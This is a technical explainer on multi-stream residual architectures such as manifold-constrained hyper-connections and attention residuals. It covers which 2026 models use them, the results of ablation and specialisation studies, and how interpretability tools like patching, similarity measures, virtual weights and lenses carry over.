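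Manifold-constrained hyper-connections use the same update rule but require $B_l$ to be doubly stochastic, like $D$. A doubly stochastic matrix has no negative entries, and each of its rows and columns adds up to one. If a coordinate is 3 in one stream and 1 in the other, multiplying by $D$ changes these values to 2.6 and 1.4, and multiplying again changes them to 2.36 and 1.64. Each new value is a weighted average of the old ones, so it can't fall outside their range. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so mixing can't amplify the streams at any depth.

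DeepSeek's models produce such a matrix by exponentiating the raw entries to make them positive, then dividing each column and then each row by its sum, 20 times. The constraint neither limits what the layers add to the streams nor stops the streams from becoming alike. In the example, further mixing would bring both values close to 2.

### Attention residuals

Attention residuals keep the outputs of earlier layers separate, and each layer weights them with a softmax. If $v_0$ is the embedding and $v_i$ the output of layer $i$, the input to layer $l$ is

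$$\text{standard: } h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} v_i \qquad\quad \text{attention residuals: } h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i, \quad \alpha_{l,i} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\left(q_l^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\right)$$

Each layer has one learned query $q_l$, which is the same for every token. The weights still vary between tokens because the earlier outputs that the query scores are different for each token. If three earlier outputs score 2, 0 and 0, they get weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, whereas an ordinary residual stream would give each a weight of one.

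*Depth Memory* (2026) notes that keeping every output takes a lot of memory. A block version adds up the outputs within each group of layers in the usual way and uses the softmax to weight the embedding, the completed sums and the current partial sum.

### Which models use these designs

DeepSeek uses manifold-constrained hyper-connections in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has four streams and 125 billion parameters, excluding some extra embedding tables, according to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026). The model's layers apply a separate gate to every coordinate of every stream when they read, and the model has no mixing matrix. The developers' report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with block attention residuals, where each block contains four attention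 layers and four MLP layers.

The evidence for two other models is less direct. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) examines the released weights of Kimi K3, which also uses the block version. The model has 93 transformer layers in eight blocks, so each read draws on at most nine sources. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing the model card, that Tencent's Hy4-preview keeps four streams and never mixes them.

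The Qwen Team compared several designs in models with 25 billion parameters, each trained on 560 billion tokens:

| Design | Loss | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| One stream | 1.617 | 50.91 |
| Four constrained streams, same weights for every token | 1.596 | 52.49 |
| Four constrained streams, weights that depend on the token | 1.594 | 54.47 |
| Four streams with gated reading and no mixing | 1.590 | 54.66 |

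Adding streams produced most of the reduction in loss, while weights that depend on the token mainly improved benchmark scores. In a separate test of 28-layer models, full attention residuals and gated streams both reached a loss of 1.762, compared with 1.789 for one stream.

### Removing and restoring streams

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested whether the streams are interchangeable. They trained a language model with 781 million parameters and four constrained streams, then took these steps at each layer:

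1. Run the model normally and record every stream. Hold the read, write and mixing weights at their values from this run.
2. Set two streams to zero and measure how far the output probabilities move from the original ones. The measure is KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes.
3. Restore one of the two streams from the recording and measure again.

The result is the share of the damage that restoring one stream repairs:

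$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{divergence with one stream restored}}{\text{divergence with both removed}}$$

If removing both streams gives a divergence of 2.0 and restoring one lowers it to 0.5, the recovery is 75%. The table shows the averages over all layers.

| Stream still missing | Stream 0 restored | Stream 1 restored | Stream 2 restored | Stream 3 restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 58.7% | 74.8% | 66.5% |
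| 1 | 84.4% | – | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| 2 | 80.6% | 58.5% | – | 71.5% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 66.6% | 72.8% | – |

Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are largely redundant, since either can repair most of the damage when the other is missing. The repair is less even between streams 1 and 3. Stream 3 repairs 82.4% of the damage when stream 1 is missing, but stream 1 repairs only 66.6% when stream 3 is missing. They found no case where the model needed both streams of a pair.

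Recovery can be high even if neither stream takes over from the other. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If two streams contribute equal amounts of the same information, removing both causes twice the change and four times the divergence of removing one, so restoring either gives 75% recovery. If they contribute equal amounts of unrelated information, restoring either gives 50%. Zeroing two whole streams is probably not a small change, so these figures are a rough guide, but the results for streams 0 and 2 are about what two near-copies would produce.

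The experiment measures how much each stream matters, not what it contains. The model was also weak, passing a knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so the researchers measured changes in all its output probabilities instead of its accuracy.

### How trained models use their streams

Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, studied smaller models, with four streams and at most a few hundred million parameters. One stream supplied most of each layer's input and received most of its output. They also trained a crosscoder on all four streams at once, and from layer 4 onwards most of the features it found were strongest in that same stream.

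One proposed explanation for the imbalance between the streams is that a small early advantage reinforces itself. If layers write slightly more to one stream, that stream's vector grows longer, contributes more to later inputs and receives more updates. Scaling the streams slightly differently at the start made them more equal and lowered perplexity in 15 of 16 comparisons.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash doesn't have a single dominant stream. Zhao and colleagues calculated the share $p_j$ of the read or write weight that each stream receives, and used these shares to calculate the effective number of streams, $1/\sum_j p_j^2$. For example, shares of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05 give 2.2. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing. Streams 0 and 1 dominated most reads in the first half of the model, while streams 2 and 3 dominated most reads in the second half.

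They then changed the finished model without retraining it:

| Change | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Keep only the three largest read or write weights | 2.4–2.7% |
| Keep only the two largest | 12.1–14.0% |
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 1.9% |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | 41.4% |
| Average mixing matrix for every token in layers 0–21 | 0.2% |

When each layer could write to only two streams, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 95.75% to 58.15%, so two streams are not enough even though the effective number is two. The mixing results show that the finished model depends on exchange between streams in its first half, but the pattern of exchange hardly needs to vary from token to token.

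Without a mixing matrix, each stream is a sum of past outputs, so researchers can calculate exactly how much of a layer's input came from each earlier layer through each stream. The Qwen Team did this for a 20-layer model with gated streams. One stream mostly carried the outputs of the first layer, layer 0, to layers in the second half of the model, while the other three carried information over short distances. The model uses linear attention in three of every four layers, including layer 0. Layer 0's linear attention output made up 13.8% of the input to the ordinary attention in layer 15, compared with 2.0% in an otherwise identical model with one stream. Five trained models all had exactly one such long-range stream. These shares measure how much each layer reads, but the Qwen Team didn't remove the long-range stream to test whether the model needs it.

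### Training streams on different objectives

In all these models, every stream serves the same objective, predicting the next token. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, gave the streams different objectives in a model that searches for documents. They added two or four streams to ModernBERT, an existing text encoder. At the final layer, half the streams produced a score based on matching words, and the other half produced a score based on meaning. In a control model, both scores used the average of all streams.

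Separate objectives improved the search results. With four streams, average ranking quality over 13 datasets (measured by nDCG@10, which is at most 1) rose from 0.4410 to 0.4529. In a larger version of the model, it rose from 0.4573 to 0.4748.

The two models behaved alike through most of the network, and the streams specialised only near the end. In the last layer of the specialised four-stream model, streams with the same objective had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, while streams with different objectives had about 0.26. Mixing between streams also decreased in the last layers. When Agarwal and colleagues retrained both models without mixing, specialisation still raised the score from 0.4415 to 0.4546, so the gain must come from how layers read from and write to the streams.

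This doesn't contradict the 41.4% increase in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because Zhao and colleagues removed mixing from a model that had learned to rely on it, while Agarwal and colleagues trained theirs without it. Alimaskina and colleagues also trained models with mixing in only every sixth position, and most of their results changed little. Agarwal and colleagues tested only one pair of objectives in a search encoder, so it's unclear whether streams in a model that generates text would specialise in the same way.

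### Which tools carry over

Ablation and activation patching still work with several streams, but researchers have to specify the stream as well as the layer and position. They also have to decide whether to hold the read, write and mixing weights fixed, because changing a stream would normally change those weights too. Stream numbers can't be compared across models, because renumbering the streams and their weights together leaves the computation unchanged.

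With attention residuals, the choice of what to patch matters more. Changing one layer's input doesn't change the stored outputs, so later layers can still read the original information. To remove that information from all later layers, researchers have to change the stored output.

Similarity measures can also be used on models with more than one residual stream, but they can disagree. In the specialised search model, cosine similarity revealed the split between objectives, while centred kernel alignment, which compares the overall arrangement of two sets of vectors, stayed close to 1. In Peng and colleagues' model, streams 1 and 3 were fairly similar by centred kernel alignment but contributed unequally to the output.

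Virtual weights, the products $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$, need a new definition. With hyper-connections, each product needs an extra factor for the route through the streams. Ouyang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Loopback Transformer*, derive such factors for many residual designs. In the notation used here, the factor from layer $u$ to layer $v$ is

$$c_{v,u} = A_v\,B_{v-1}\cdots B_{u+1}\,C_u$$

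The factor is 0.456 when the write weights are 1 and 0.2, the matrix $D$ mixes the streams once, and the read weights are 0.5 and 0.1. It is always one in a standard model, and with attention residuals it is the softmax weight $\alpha_{v,u}$.

Since the factor is a single number, it changes how strongly two layers are connected but not which directions connect them. However, it can vary from token to token, so it can't be determined from the weights alone. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, average mixing matrices might give a good approximation, although Zhao and colleagues didn't test average read and write weights. The gates in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scale each coordinate separately, so they can also change which directions connect the layers. This scaling gives the coordinate axes a special role that they don't have in an ordinary residual stream.

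To use a lens on these models, a researcher must choose which vector to translate. With hyper-connections, the vector could be a single stream or the combination of streams that the next layer reads. A Jacobian lens for single streams would need a separate matrix for each stream. With attention residuals, each layer's input is a mixture of earlier outputs made only for that layer. A concept could therefore be missing from the readout at layer 20 and reappear at layer 25, because layer 25 reads it directly from an earlier output that layer 20 gave little weight.
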